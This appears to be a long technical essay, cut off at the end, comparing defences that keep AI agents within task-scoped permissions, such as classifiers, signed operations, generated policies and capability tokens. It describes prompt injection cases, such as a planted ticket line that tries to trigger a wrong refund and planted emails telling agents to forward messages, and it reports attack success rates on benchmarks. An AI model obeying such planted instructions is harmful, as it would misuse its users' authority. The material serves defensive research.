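The main measure weights each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. There are four permissions in the highest tier, eight in the middle and three in the lowest, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The share removed is

1 − (weight of granted permissions ÷ 31).

| What the agent receives | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
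|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

Reading the task removes about three times as much exposure as looking up the role. But the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding the ceiling raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4% but made the system worse, because two tasks each lost one permission they needed.

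Noyan's figures also imply an upper limit on a useful score. The classifier alone leaves an average of 4.89 points of exposure per task, of which 0.53 comes from permissions the task does not need and 4.36 from permissions in legitimate use. Even a perfect system could therefore reduce exposure by no more than about 86%, and any higher score would mean that some tasks had lost permissions they needed. The classifier is already close to this limit, so under-grants are the more informative result.

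Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system would be practical only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and, on average, at least 90% of the permissions granted were necessary. None of the settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that Noyan tried as the classifier, under-granted on 11% of tasks but gave unneeded permissions to 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same thresholds. With only 100 test tasks, the small model's true under-grant rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 14% and 30%.

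If the 21% rate held at Dana's desk, 420 of the day's 2,000 tasks would stop for lack of a permission, and someone would have to approve it or finish the work by hand. Noyan suggests companies could first run the system in an observation mode, which leaves the role's permissions in place and logs each action the classifier would have blocked.

The check for forbidden combinations never triggered behind the classifier. Noyan also tested the check without the classifier, as a backstop for when an attacker bypasses it. On its own, the check reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Almost all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair. Noyan proposes an untested version that runs the check while the agent works and blocks the second permission only if the agent has already used the first.

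A harder problem for Dana's shop is that each of the 15 permissions covers a whole tool. For her request, such a classifier would grant the refund and ticket tools and withhold the rest. But the line the customer planted in ticket 311 requires the same two tools, so the agent could still refund any order, even though the measured exposure would fall sharply. A company can likewise close its permission gap without protecting individual records. In Noyan's error analysis, database reading accounts for 34% of the remaining risk from over-grants, and Noyan recommends splitting such permissions into finer ones before trying to improve the classifier.

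### Checking the exact call against the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this weakness. It distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer 100 dollars to Bob". OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, authorizes operators. A narrower scope such as "transfer up to 500 dollars" still allows any recipient, and a scope set in advance can't specify an amount that depends on a balance that hasn't been looked up yet. The paper's system, PAuth, authorizes the operation, including its arguments.

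In their main example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over 1,000 dollars, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The steps are as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine the call this bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call the result an NL slice, where NL stands for natural language. Chase's slice describes a transfer to the user's Citi card of a quarter of the balance Citi reports, provided the balance is over 1,000 dollars.
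4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in an envelope, which contains the value, the call that produced it and Citi's signature.
5. The agent sends Chase the transfer request with the envelope attached, and Chase compares them with its slice.

Let b be the balance that Citi signed, a the amount requested and r the recipient. Chase accepts the transfer only if

b > 1000, a = b ÷ 4 and r = the user's Citi card.

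| Request from the agent | Result at Chase |
|---|---|
| $300 to the Citi card | accepted |
| $301 to the Citi card | Chase asks the user |
| $300 to John's account | Chase asks the user |
| $400 to the Citi card, with a $1,600 balance the agent made up | refused, since Citi's signature is missing |

The envelope addresses a problem in AWS's refund example, where a rule took the order date from the model. With the envelope, the agent carries the balance from one bank to the other but cannot change it.

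In Dana's case, the payment service would expect a refund of 40 euros on order 8812, and the ticket system would expect an entry in ticket 311. Dana's sentence contains both values, so neither service needs an envelope. The request for order 9400 would not match, and the payment service would prompt Dana to confirm a refund of 480 euros on that order. If she had asked the agent to refund the delivery charge without naming an amount, the order system could have signed the charge and the payment service could have checked it.

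A repeated refund might still get through. In the check Sharma and colleagues describe, a call passes if it matches a rule. They do not mention counting how often a rule has matched, so the shop would still have to count refunds itself. They also leave it to each service to stop an agent from replaying an approved call in another session.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. Most came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks for studying prompt injection. After running each task correctly, they sent calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't require, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 of these calls. When PAuth blocked a call, the server asked the user for permission, so the figure measures how well PAuth detects a mismatch, not whether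 the user then gives the right answer.

The perfect score for legitimate tasks also depends on careful wording of the tasks. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, using details in a message from Bob to Alice. The researchers rewrote it to give the colleague's name, her email address and the channels she should join. With the original wordings, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user, though all 634 improper calls were still blocked.

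PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user reads it before signing, that the model translates it correctly and that each server reports its own data accurately. The last assumption is reasonable, because a wrong balance from Citi would be a problem for the user even without an agent.

The translation deserves more doubt. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but they acknowledge that the tasks are favourable. They argue that a mistake would nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because a faulty rule would let an attack through only if its values happened to match the attacker's. That is convincing for a wrong account number but less so for a missing condition. If the model overlooked "if it is over 1,000 dollars", Chase would pay a quarter of a 600-dollar balance without any such match.

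PAuth also requires more of the services than the other systems do. Every server has to run a language model and see the full text of the task. The translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents per task at each server, or 4 to 76 dollars for a day's 2,000 refunds. An organization can avoid changing each service by putting the checks in a trusted proxy, which then holds the ordinary OAuth tokens. This would be easier for a shop that runs its own payment and ticket systems.

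### Policies that a language model writes

Two other systems put a single checkpoint between the agent and its tools. In both, a language model writes a policy for the task and ordinary code enforces it. The systems differ in what the policy-writing model may read.

In Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, developed at Google, the model writes one policy when the request arrives. It reads the request, the documentation for the tools and whatever other information the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name and the names of files. It never sees the content of emails or documents. The policy states which tools the agent may use, with what arguments, and gives a reason for each rule that a person can check. (Noyan describes Conseca as writing a policy for every action, but it writes one per request and checks each action against it.)

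Tsai and Bagdasarian tried it on 20 file and email tasks, with five runs of each.

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of 20 | Blocked improper forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0 | yes |
| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 | yes |

The last column shows the results of a test in which a planted email told the agent to forward messages about security flaws to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was to sort the inbox. With Conseca, it could forward them only when its task was to do whatever urgent emails asked. The experiment shows that a generated policy can stop an improper action with little loss of finished work, but one planted email is too few to estimate how often it would do so.

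The paper's sample policy also shows how a grant can be too wide even without an attack. The policy is meant to let the agent send urgent replies only to colleagues. It enforces this by searching the recipient's address for "@work.com", so an address at "work.com.example.net" would also pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such text patterns are error-prone and suggest a simpler rule language.

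*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change while the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account.

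A solver like the one used with Cedar classifies each proposal. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the system adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The limit on Slack posts satisfies this condition, so it takes effect at once. The earlier proposal added tools, so it needed approval. If one of the recent messages contained a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, the model could be led to propose permission to send email. The solver would detect that this expands the agent's permissions, and the approver could refuse it.

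Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another collection of prompt injection attacks.

| Test and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy kept unchanged | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, all expansions approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a careful person approves | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, all expansions approved automatically | 3.9% |

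Most of the benefit on AgentDojo comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it has seen any untrusted text. This is good evidence for deriving permissions from the task. The formal guarantee that permissions never grow without approval contributes little to the main results. The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so protection in those runs depended on the model proposing sensible policies.

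*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because hostile tool results could lead its update mechanism to relax the policy. Shi and colleagues tested this by planting text telling the policy model to allow the attacker's tools. With every expansion again approved, attacks succeeded only slightly more often. This result is reassuring about the three kinds of attack they tested. An attacker who found better wording would face no further obstacle in this setting, but would still have to get past the solver and a real approver if the company used them.

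In the test with human approval, the researchers assumed an approver who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject any malicious address, so the 0% result shows what a very attentive person could achieve. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but the share of tasks that needed it may be higher because a task can involve several updates.

The four systems differ mainly in when they set the permissions and what they read to do so.

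| System | When it sets the permissions | What it reads | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | before the task starts | task description and department | tools |
| PAuth | when the user submits the task | signed task and tool descriptions | tools, arguments and the source of each value |
| Conseca | when the request arrives | request, tool documentation and trusted facts | tools and arguments |
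| Progent | at the start and after tool results | request and tools, then also tool results | tools and arguments |

Planted text in ticket 311 would not affect the permissions in the first three systems, because they set permissions before the agent opens the ticket. In Progent, the text could affect a proposed update to the permissions.

### When the task is vague

Keeping untrusted text out of the decision has a price, because sometimes that text contains the details of the task. Suppose Dana writes, "Give the customer in ticket 311 the refund they asked for," and the order number and amount appear only in the customer's message. If the four systems worked as designed, they would probably respond like this:

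| System | "Refund order 8812 for 40 euros" | "Give the customer the refund they asked for" |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | refund tool, any order | refund tool, any order |
| PAuth | that refund only | asks Dana about the exact refund |
| Conseca | that refund only | allows no refund or allows far too many |
| Progent | that refund only | adds the refund after reading the ticket, if the approver agrees |

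Tsai and Bagdasarian describe this as a fundamental limit of their design. When a policy is written from the request alone, there is no way to predict which actions a manager's email will require. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, add that an agent's needs can change as it discovers new steps, so an estimate made at the start may be too narrow or too broad. They propose giving the agent a small set of permissions and a limited budget that each temporary addition draws down. They have not yet tested the idea.

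Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem from authorization, because OAuth grants an overly broad permission even for a perfectly clear request to pay Bob 100 dollars. They are right about OAuth, but PAuth uses the wording of the request to decide what to allow, so for PAuth the two problems are hard to separate.

In one of their own examples, a user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice searches recent transactions for an incoming payment of 10.00 and allows a refund to whoever sent it. If two people had each sent that amount, the slice would choose the first one in the list, so the money could go to the wrong person even though every signature would be valid.

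As a practical remedy, they propose that the agent fill in missing details before the user signs. In Dana's case, the agent would read the ticket, rewrite her request as "refund order 8812 for 40 euros" and highlight the new details for her to confirm. But the agent has just read the customer's message, which might lead it to propose order 9400 and 480 euros instead. The protection then depends on Dana noticing. She is more likely to notice than if she were asked to grant "refund access", because she can see the order and the amount, but she may have to open the ticket to check them.

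### When the task text is poisoned

A different attack puts the false instruction into the task description. Dana might paste the customer's whole email into her request and add, "Please deal with this." If the email includes a sentence about order 9400, the software that derives the permissions treats that sentence as part of her instruction.

Surapani and colleagues describe a related problem as circular. If the model that needs permission also writes the policy, a manipulated prompt can make it grant itself more authority. Noyan, PAuth and Conseca avoid the most direct form of this problem by using a separate model to set the permissions. This helps when only the agent reads the hostile text, but a sentence in a pasted email that both models read may mislead both.

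None of the four evaluations measures how often this happens. Noyan used only legitimate requests and acknowledges that the classifier would over-grant on a poisoned description. Shi and colleagues assume the user's request is harmless and put their attacks in tool results. Tsai and Bagdasarian also trust what the user types. Sharma and colleagues sent improper calls to servers that had already derived their rules from clean tasks. The low attack rates in these studies are therefore weak evidence of how the systems would handle tasks that contain text from strangers.

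Noyan answers that the damage is limited, because a fooled classifier can grant at most what the role allows, minus the forbidden combinations. Progent has a similar safeguard in which a company writes fixed rules in advance that generated policies cannot override. These limits are worthwhile, but in Dana's shop the limit is the whole support role, which is the access the task-based grant was supposed to reduce.

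Surapani and colleagues list three possible improvements, none of which yet comes with formal guarantees. The system could show Dana the proposed permissions and let her approve, narrow or reject them, though this would take up her attention. Researchers could develop a way to translate ordinary language into permissions with provable properties, but that would require advances in both language understanding and policy theory. Or a company could approve templates in advance, as in Silverlock's design, which would be less flexible but make the limits easier to verify.

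Templates look like the most practical of these for a refund desk. A refund template could take the order number from Dana's text but require the shop's database to confirm that the order belongs to the customer in ticket 311 and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. A pasted email could then redirect the refund only to another of that customer's orders. The customer might still get too much money back on a genuine order, so the template limits the harm but does not establish what Dana intended.

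Such checks matter even more when no employee writes the task. Many support agents could start work as soon as a customer's message arrives, with that message as the only task description. A classifier could still infer that the message concerns a refund, and a server could still derive an exact call from it, but both results would reflect what the customer wants. The system would need another source to establish whether the shop has agreed to pay.

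## The fourth view: put the authority in the request, not in the caller's identity

In the three views so far, the agent identifies itself to the payment service, and another component works out whether that agent may refund that order. Supporters of capabilities want the agent to send the permission with the request instead. For Dana's refund, the grant service would issue a grant for order 8812 because of her instruction, and the agent would include it in the request. A request without the grant would fail no matter who sent it.

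Proponents of this view argue that a caller's identity is the same in every request. The support agent works for 50 employees, and its identity doesn't show whose authority it is using for a given call or which of its rights the call is meant to use. The service therefore allows the call if any of the agent's rights would cover it. A grant attached to the call limits it to one right and one purpose.

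### Sending an identity or sending a right

*From ABAC to ZBAC* (Karp, Haury and Davis, 2009) sorts access control systems by what the user submits with a request. In most systems, the user submits an authentication, which proves an identity, a role or some attributes, and the service looks up what that proof allows. In what the paper calls authorization-based access control, the user submits an authorization, which explicitly grants a right. Users still log in, but earlier and within their own organization. Dana would log in to the grant service, and the payment service would only check that the grant was valid.

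By this test, roles and attributes fall in the same category as simple lists of users. The Cedar rule and the task object do too, because the agent submits its identity and a task number, and neither grants anything by itself.

Karp and colleagues give the example of a user who copies one file to another but enters the two names in the wrong order. She can read and write both files, so the system overwrites the one she meant to keep. If she could attach read-only permission to the original and write permission to the copy, the swapped call would fail.

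The problem gets worse when one service calls another. In a US Navy evaluation, a user's portal called a service named ATO, which called another named Track. It was unclear whose permissions Track should check. If it checked ATO's, the user could get things that only ATO was allowed to request. If it checked the user's, ATO could do anything the user was allowed to do at Track, whether or not she had asked for it.

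The Navy's implementers sent Track the attributes of both the user and ATO. To avoid the remaining risk, they assumed either that the user fully trusted ATO and every service behind it, or that Track accepted only requests the user had signed, which reduced ATO to a router. Under the authorization-based design, the user would give ATO only the rights at Track needed for her request. ATO would use those rights for her request and its own rights for its own work.

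Karp and colleagues then add a resource that the user chooses. Alice asks Bob's backup service to save data from a source she names, and Bob's service uses Carol's copying service. If Carol's service checks its own permissions, Alice can name a source that she may not read but Carol's service may. The copy then succeeds, which makes Carol's service a confused deputy. If the request carries the rights instead, Alice has to pass Bob's service a right to read the source. Bob's service then passes Carol's service only that right and a right to write the copy.

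This is a strong design argument, but Karp and colleagues report no measurements of their version in the Navy's setting. They also admit that the two types are not clearly separate, since many identity-based systems internally create authorizations that users never see. The support agent's ordinary access token is already a very broad authorization of this kind.

### The refund with a grant attached

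*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists what a task-scoped capability should contain: the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and any approval it requires. For Dana's refund, the grant service could sign a token with these contents:

```
action:    refund
order:     8812
limit:     4000 cents
uses:      1
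holder:    support agent, task t1
expires:   10:10
pass on:   no
```

A second token would let the agent read ticket 311 and add an entry. The shop would also remove the agent from the support role, so that the payment service would accept its requests only when a token authorized them.

| Request from the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| €40 on order 8812, with the refund token | accepted |
| €480 on order 9400, with the same token | refused, since the token is for order 8812 |
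| €480 on order 9400, with no token | refused |
| another €40 on order 8812, with the same token | refused, since the token allows one use |
| a false entry in ticket 311, with the ticket token | accepted |

The Cedar rule and the task object would also have blocked the refund on order 9400. But under Cedar, a missing grant record could restore the role's 500-euro limit if the shop had kept the role, whereas a missing token makes the refund fail. The payment service can also verify the token's signature without looking up open tasks in a database, although it still has to record which tokens the agent has used.

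If the agent also has task t2 open, as in the earlier example, it holds a valid token for order 9400 as well. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) acknowledges that capabilities solve the confused deputy problem for a single call, but a program working through several steps may hold unrelated rights at once. If the agent's software keeps all its tokens together and attaches whichever one fits, the customer's line in ticket 311 still produces the 480-euro refund. To prevent this, the software has to keep the tokens for t1 and t2 apart.

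It also matters whether the system issues a token before or after the agent reads untrusted text. In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent's software requests a token only after the model has proposed a call. A policy engine checks the call and, if it passes, issues a token that may last 30 seconds and allow one use. The agent has already read the untrusted text by then, so the protection comes mainly from the policy engine's checks. The grant service, by contrast, would issue Dana's token before the agent opened the ticket, so nothing in the ticket could change the token's terms.

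The word "capability" can also mislead buyers. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three offer what he calls capability gating, which limits the tools the model can call. By default, none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. In his test, LangChain forwarded a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add the missing check themselves.

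### Seven properties of capability systems

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access control lists and capability lists are not equivalent, though textbooks often suggest they are by presenting them as the columns and rows of one matrix. Its reason is that the matrix is only a snapshot, which leaves out how permissions change and how a program refers to the thing it wants to use.

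With an access control list, the agent needs a separate way to refer to the order, such as its number. An entry in a capability list can both identify the order and grant access to it. The names in an access control list must also stay up to date, which is difficult when programs start and stop all the time. In practice, the lists therefore contain user accounts, and every program a user runs gets the same permissions.

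Miller and colleagues turn these differences into seven properties, each with a test:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | Does naming a resource always carry the right to use it? |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | Can a running program create others with permissions of their own? |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Do holders manage their own rights, instead of someone managing a list for each resource? |
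| D. No ambient authority | Must a program choose which right it is using? |
| E. Composability of authorities | Can a resource also hold and use rights? |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | Does a program need access to another program before it can pass a right to it? |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | Can permissions cover individual things created while the system runs? |

Properties A and D matter most for confused deputies. D makes it possible to keep rights for different purposes separate, as in Hardy's solution for the compiler. A program could still mix them up, for instance by trying every right it held until one worked. With A, the compiler's user could not have named the billing file without a right to it. A implies D, because every request has to name a resource and the name comes with the right to use it.

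B and G are necessary but not sufficient for least privilege. To limit a program to one task, a system must be able to distinguish that program from the user's other programs, and the task's order from other orders. E makes it possible to withdraw a right, and F makes it possible to stop rights from spreading.

All seven properties hold in what Miller and colleagues call object-capability systems, where a right is a protected reference inside an operating system or a programming language. By contrast, they compare signed certificates to keys, because holders can give copies to anyone. SPKI, a certificate system they examined, has properties B, C, D and G but not A or F, and they consider E possible but unusual. A task token is also signed data, so of the systems in their study it most resembles SPKI.

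### Which arrangements have the properties

The table below applies Miller and colleagues' tests to the shop. They did not rate the arrangements that companies now use for agents. In the table, the timed elevation is the whole support role for ten minutes, the policy is the Cedar rule with its grant record, and the task object is t1 in OpenFGA. The token is the signed token for order 8812, in a version that the agent may narrow and pass on. "Imitated" means a central service or gateway produces a similar effect.

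| Property | Standing role | Timed elevation | Per-request policy | Task object | Task-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | absent | absent | absent | absent | imitated |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | absent | absent | imitated | imitated | present |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | absent | imitated | absent | imitated | present |
| D. No ambient authority | absent | absent | imitated | imitated | present |
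| E. Composability of authorities | absent | absent | imitated | imitated | imitated |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | absent | absent | absent | imitated | imitated |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | absent | absent | present | present | present |

Several of these ratings are open to dispute.

Anyone can type the order number "9400", but typing it doesn't give them a right to that order. This is true even with tokens, which is why SPKI fails the test. The shop could come close to passing by removing the order number from the refund request and having the payment service read it from the token. The agent then couldn't request a refund on an order without presenting a right to it. AgentCap doesn't go this far, because its gateway compares the resource in the request with the one in the token.

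**B and C.** The grant service can create a narrower task for a helper agent, but the support agent has to ask for it. With some tokens, the holder can do this alone. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes tokens that agents narrow offline, without contacting the issuer. In AgentCap, an agent signs a token for its helper, and the gateway accepts it only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of times holders may still pass the right on. The marked letters belong to the helper's token. If the company has to register every helper first, B is only imitated. Timed elevation imitates C because the holder can switch a role on and off, though it can't give part of the role to a helper.

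An activated role applies to every call the agent makes for the next ten minutes, so activating one does not choose a right for a particular request. The policy and the task object do better because each request includes a task identifier, but they depend on the software around the model to attach the correct one. The token puts the authority in the request only if that software also picks the token by task.

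**E.** A gateway can hold the shop's real payment credential and accept narrower requests from the agent. The agent then uses the gateway as a resource, and the gateway uses the payment service. Any of the arrangements could have such a gateway in front of it, but a role works without one.

**F.** Holders of a role can't delegate it, so there is no delegation channel to control. A token is text, so an agent can send it anywhere it can send a message. Binding the token to one agent imitates control over delegation, because a copy is useless to anyone else.

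**G.** Miller and colleagues say access control lists have this property, since a list can name a single new file. The support role lacks it because the role can't name a single new order. The role resembles a mechanism they criticize, the "POSIX capabilities" of Unix-like systems, in which one flag lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer.

Rajani and colleagues point out that property A is the only one Miller and colleagues consider impossible for access control lists. The others are missing in practice, but an identity-based system could have them in theory. This fits the table, where a grant service supplies most of what roles lack. A property supplied this way is only as reliable as the grant service, and the task limit fails entirely if the service attaches the wrong task number.

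### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

Rajani and colleagues compared access control and capabilities in a small programming language whose programs can read and write memory locations. Each piece of code runs with a fixed level of authority. Under access control, the system checks that authority whenever the code writes to a location. Under the capability rules, which model property A, the system checks earlier and stops code from obtaining a write reference that it may not use.

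They proved that access control is strictly more permissive. If s and s′ are two states of a program and its memory, then

s →C s′ implies s →A s′,

where C stands for the capability rules and A for access control. Every step that the capability rules allow is also possible under access control, but the reverse is false. Suppose the agent may edit ticket 311 but may not refund order 9400, and it wants to store a refund right for that order in the ticket for a manager to use. Access control allows this because the agent hasn't refunded anything. The capability rules stop it, because the agent may not hold that right even to pass it on.

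Both sets of rules prevent code from writing where it has no authority to write. A confused deputy has that authority, so Rajani and colleagues needed a separate definition. They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for everything the attacker wants to change, either the attacker's actions don't affect the final value or the attacker could have written that value directly.

Capabilities meet this standard when the attacker has to supply the reference, but they can fail when the deputy already holds the right and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. Three simple programs for the shop, modelled on examples in the paper, show the difference. In each, the customer controls the text of the ticket.

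| What the program does | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds €40 on the order the customer specifies | attack works | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Refunds order 8812 by the amount the customer specifies | attack works | attack works | blocked | blocked |
| Refunds €40 on order 8812 if the ticket contains "damaged", and €10 otherwise | attack works | attack works | attack works | blocked |

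If the program chooses between two fixed refund amounts by checking the ticket for the word "damaged", the customer decides which amount it uses, even though no value is copied from the ticket into the refund. To catch this, the system has to label each value with the least trusted source that affected it and apply the same label to everything inside an "if" that depends on that value. Tracking only copied values takes less work but misses this case.

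Full tracking stops every attack that fits the definition, but it also blocks harmless programs, so Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark code as "endorsed" when it deliberately acts on someone else's behalf. Tracking would be especially strict with a language model, whose output can depend on everything it has read. Once the agent had opened ticket 311, the customer would count as an influence on every later call, including the refund Dana asked for. Checking the order and amount against Dana's grant could serve as the endorsement for that refund.

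The proof also applies less to tokens than the word "capability" suggests. Rajani and colleagues discuss an earlier model in which rights are unforgeable tokens and programs can name resources without holding a token for them. They consider this model closer to their access control rules than to their capability rules, because it lacks property A. On that view, a signed token for order 8812 is a very narrow form of access control.

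Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reached a similar conclusion about influence and added a limited form of source tracking to their tokens. The policy marks certain values as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. If a recipient appears in untrusted text but not in the user's request or other trusted data, the policy engine refuses the call. Like PAuth's signed values, this check protects details that pass through the model. They tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection attacks.

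| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss of completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the agent's written reply, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used values that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or arrived through data it hadn't marked as untrusted. The results are encouraging, but the researchers ran each setting once and wrote the policies by hand from the benchmarks' tools and user tasks. A company would not have a complete list of its employees' future requests. The benchmark figures also combine all of AgentCap's checks, so they don't show how much the tokens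 contributed.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves another limit. A monitor that checks rights but ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks through a channel that the agent may use and outsiders can see. For example, if the customer can read ticket 311, an agent that had seen another customer's address could write it there with a valid token. In 90 multi-turn test runs, the paper's system reduced leakage from 0.844 to 0.20 while the agents still completed their tasks. The paper recommends combining capabilities with checks on content.

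### Can anyone take a capability back?

Miller and colleagues describe a way to revoke access granted through a capability, answering the long-standing objection that nobody else can remove a capability once a program holds it. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She gives him a capability to use a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. When she turns it off, Bob still has his capability, but his messages no longer reach Carol. Anyone Bob shared it with loses access too. The shop could do the same with a small program that accepts refunds only for order 8812, and shut it down when Dana's task ends.

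This answer depends on property E, and Miller and colleagues concede that the objection is correct for rights that work like keys. Signed tokens are usually of that kind. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a proposal from Accenture Labs, say that if services check tokens entirely offline, revoking one is extremely hard or even impossible. They suggest three designs:

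- Tokens expire after about five minutes, and agents have to renew them.
- The service checks every token in the chain back to the original grant, which takes longer as the chain grows.
- The issuer publishes a compact cryptographic summary of the valid tokens, which is complex to manage.

They think an online check is usually worth the delay. That is probably right for refunds, but the check makes the payment service depend on a central service again, as the Cedar rule does.

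Revoking access can also be difficult when it is tied to identity. In an example from Karp and colleagues, Alice asks Carol to give Bob access to a shared document and later asks her to revoke it. Dave may also have asked for Bob to have access, but the document's access list doesn't record who asked for what. If Carol removes Bob, she may stop his work for Dave. If Alice and Dave each give Bob a separate grant, Alice can cancel hers without affecting Dave's.

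If an administrator suspects that the support agent has been hijacked and wants to stop everything it is doing, however, suspending its account is quicker than finding every token. A company can use tokens and still have this quick shutoff if the payment service accepts a token only from an agent whose account is still active.

### Audit and responsibility

An access control list can show everyone who may use a resource. If holders can narrow and pass on tokens by themselves, no such list exists, and the shop can't say for certain who could refund order 8812 right now. The payment service's log would show the tokens that agents have used but not their unused ones. DelegateGuard avoids this by keeping all its capabilities in a central table, where revoking one also revokes every capability derived from it.

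Capabilities are better at showing why someone has access. When Carol adds Bob at Alice's request, the log records Carol's change but not Alice's responsibility for it. If the procedure is too much trouble, Alice may tell Bob her password, and his name will never appear in the log. With grants, what Bob presents includes the chain from Alice to him. AgentCap also puts the identifier of the decision's audit record into the token before signing it, so an investigator can trace a refund to the decision that allowed it.

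Neither kind of record shows why a model made a call. A chain from Dana to the support agent would look the same whether Dana asked for the entry in ticket 311 or the customer's text misled the agent into writing it.

### Leaked tokens

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the basic weakness of authority that travels with a request, which is that whoever holds the token can use every right in it. Miller and colleagues argue that most capability systems keep rights separate from ordinary data, so a program can't copy a right into a message. Signed tokens lack that protection. A language model works with text, and planted instructions could cause it to include a token in an email.

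Subramanian and Sengupta propose binding each token to one agent's private key. A service can test this binding by sending a random string for the agent to sign. They also propose keeping the keys in a wallet, a separate program that signs for the agent without showing the keys to the model. They acknowledge that careful implementation would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it.

Binding makes the decision depend on the caller's identity again, although that identity no longer determines what the caller may do. Binding also doesn't help when the rightful holder is misled. As Surapani and colleagues observe, proof that an agent holds the right key doesn't show that the model chose a tool for an authorized purpose.

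In a mailing-list post also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) complained that one can "demolish" any myth with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. He gave no specific counterexample, but his complaint is partly valid for tokens, because several of the best answers to the critics rely on protected references that ordinary web services don't have.

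A token like Dana's does limit the loss from a theft. A thief with the agent's login could refund up to 500 euros on any order, while a thief with Dana's token could refund 40 euros on order 8812, once, before 10:10. Anyone who found the PocketOS token could also use it, but that token covered the whole account.

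## Whether delegated tokens prevent misuse of borrowed authority

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, not whether the user was allowed to write there. An identity-based system can prevent this without capabilities if each request identifies both the program and the user it is working for. Microsoft and Auth0 now issue tokens that identify both an agent and its user.

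Supporters of capabilities object that a token containing Dana's identity lets a misled agent refund any order, because Dana is allowed to. Karp and colleagues made the same point about the Navy's services. Whether the objection holds depends on whose authority the attacker wants to borrow.

### Exchanging one token for another

The usual way to get a token with two identities is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out in January 2020. Engineers usually call the standard RFC 8693. It covers a service that receives a user's request and has to call another service to complete it. The first service trades the token it received for one that the other service will accept. For Dana's refund, the exchange could work like this:

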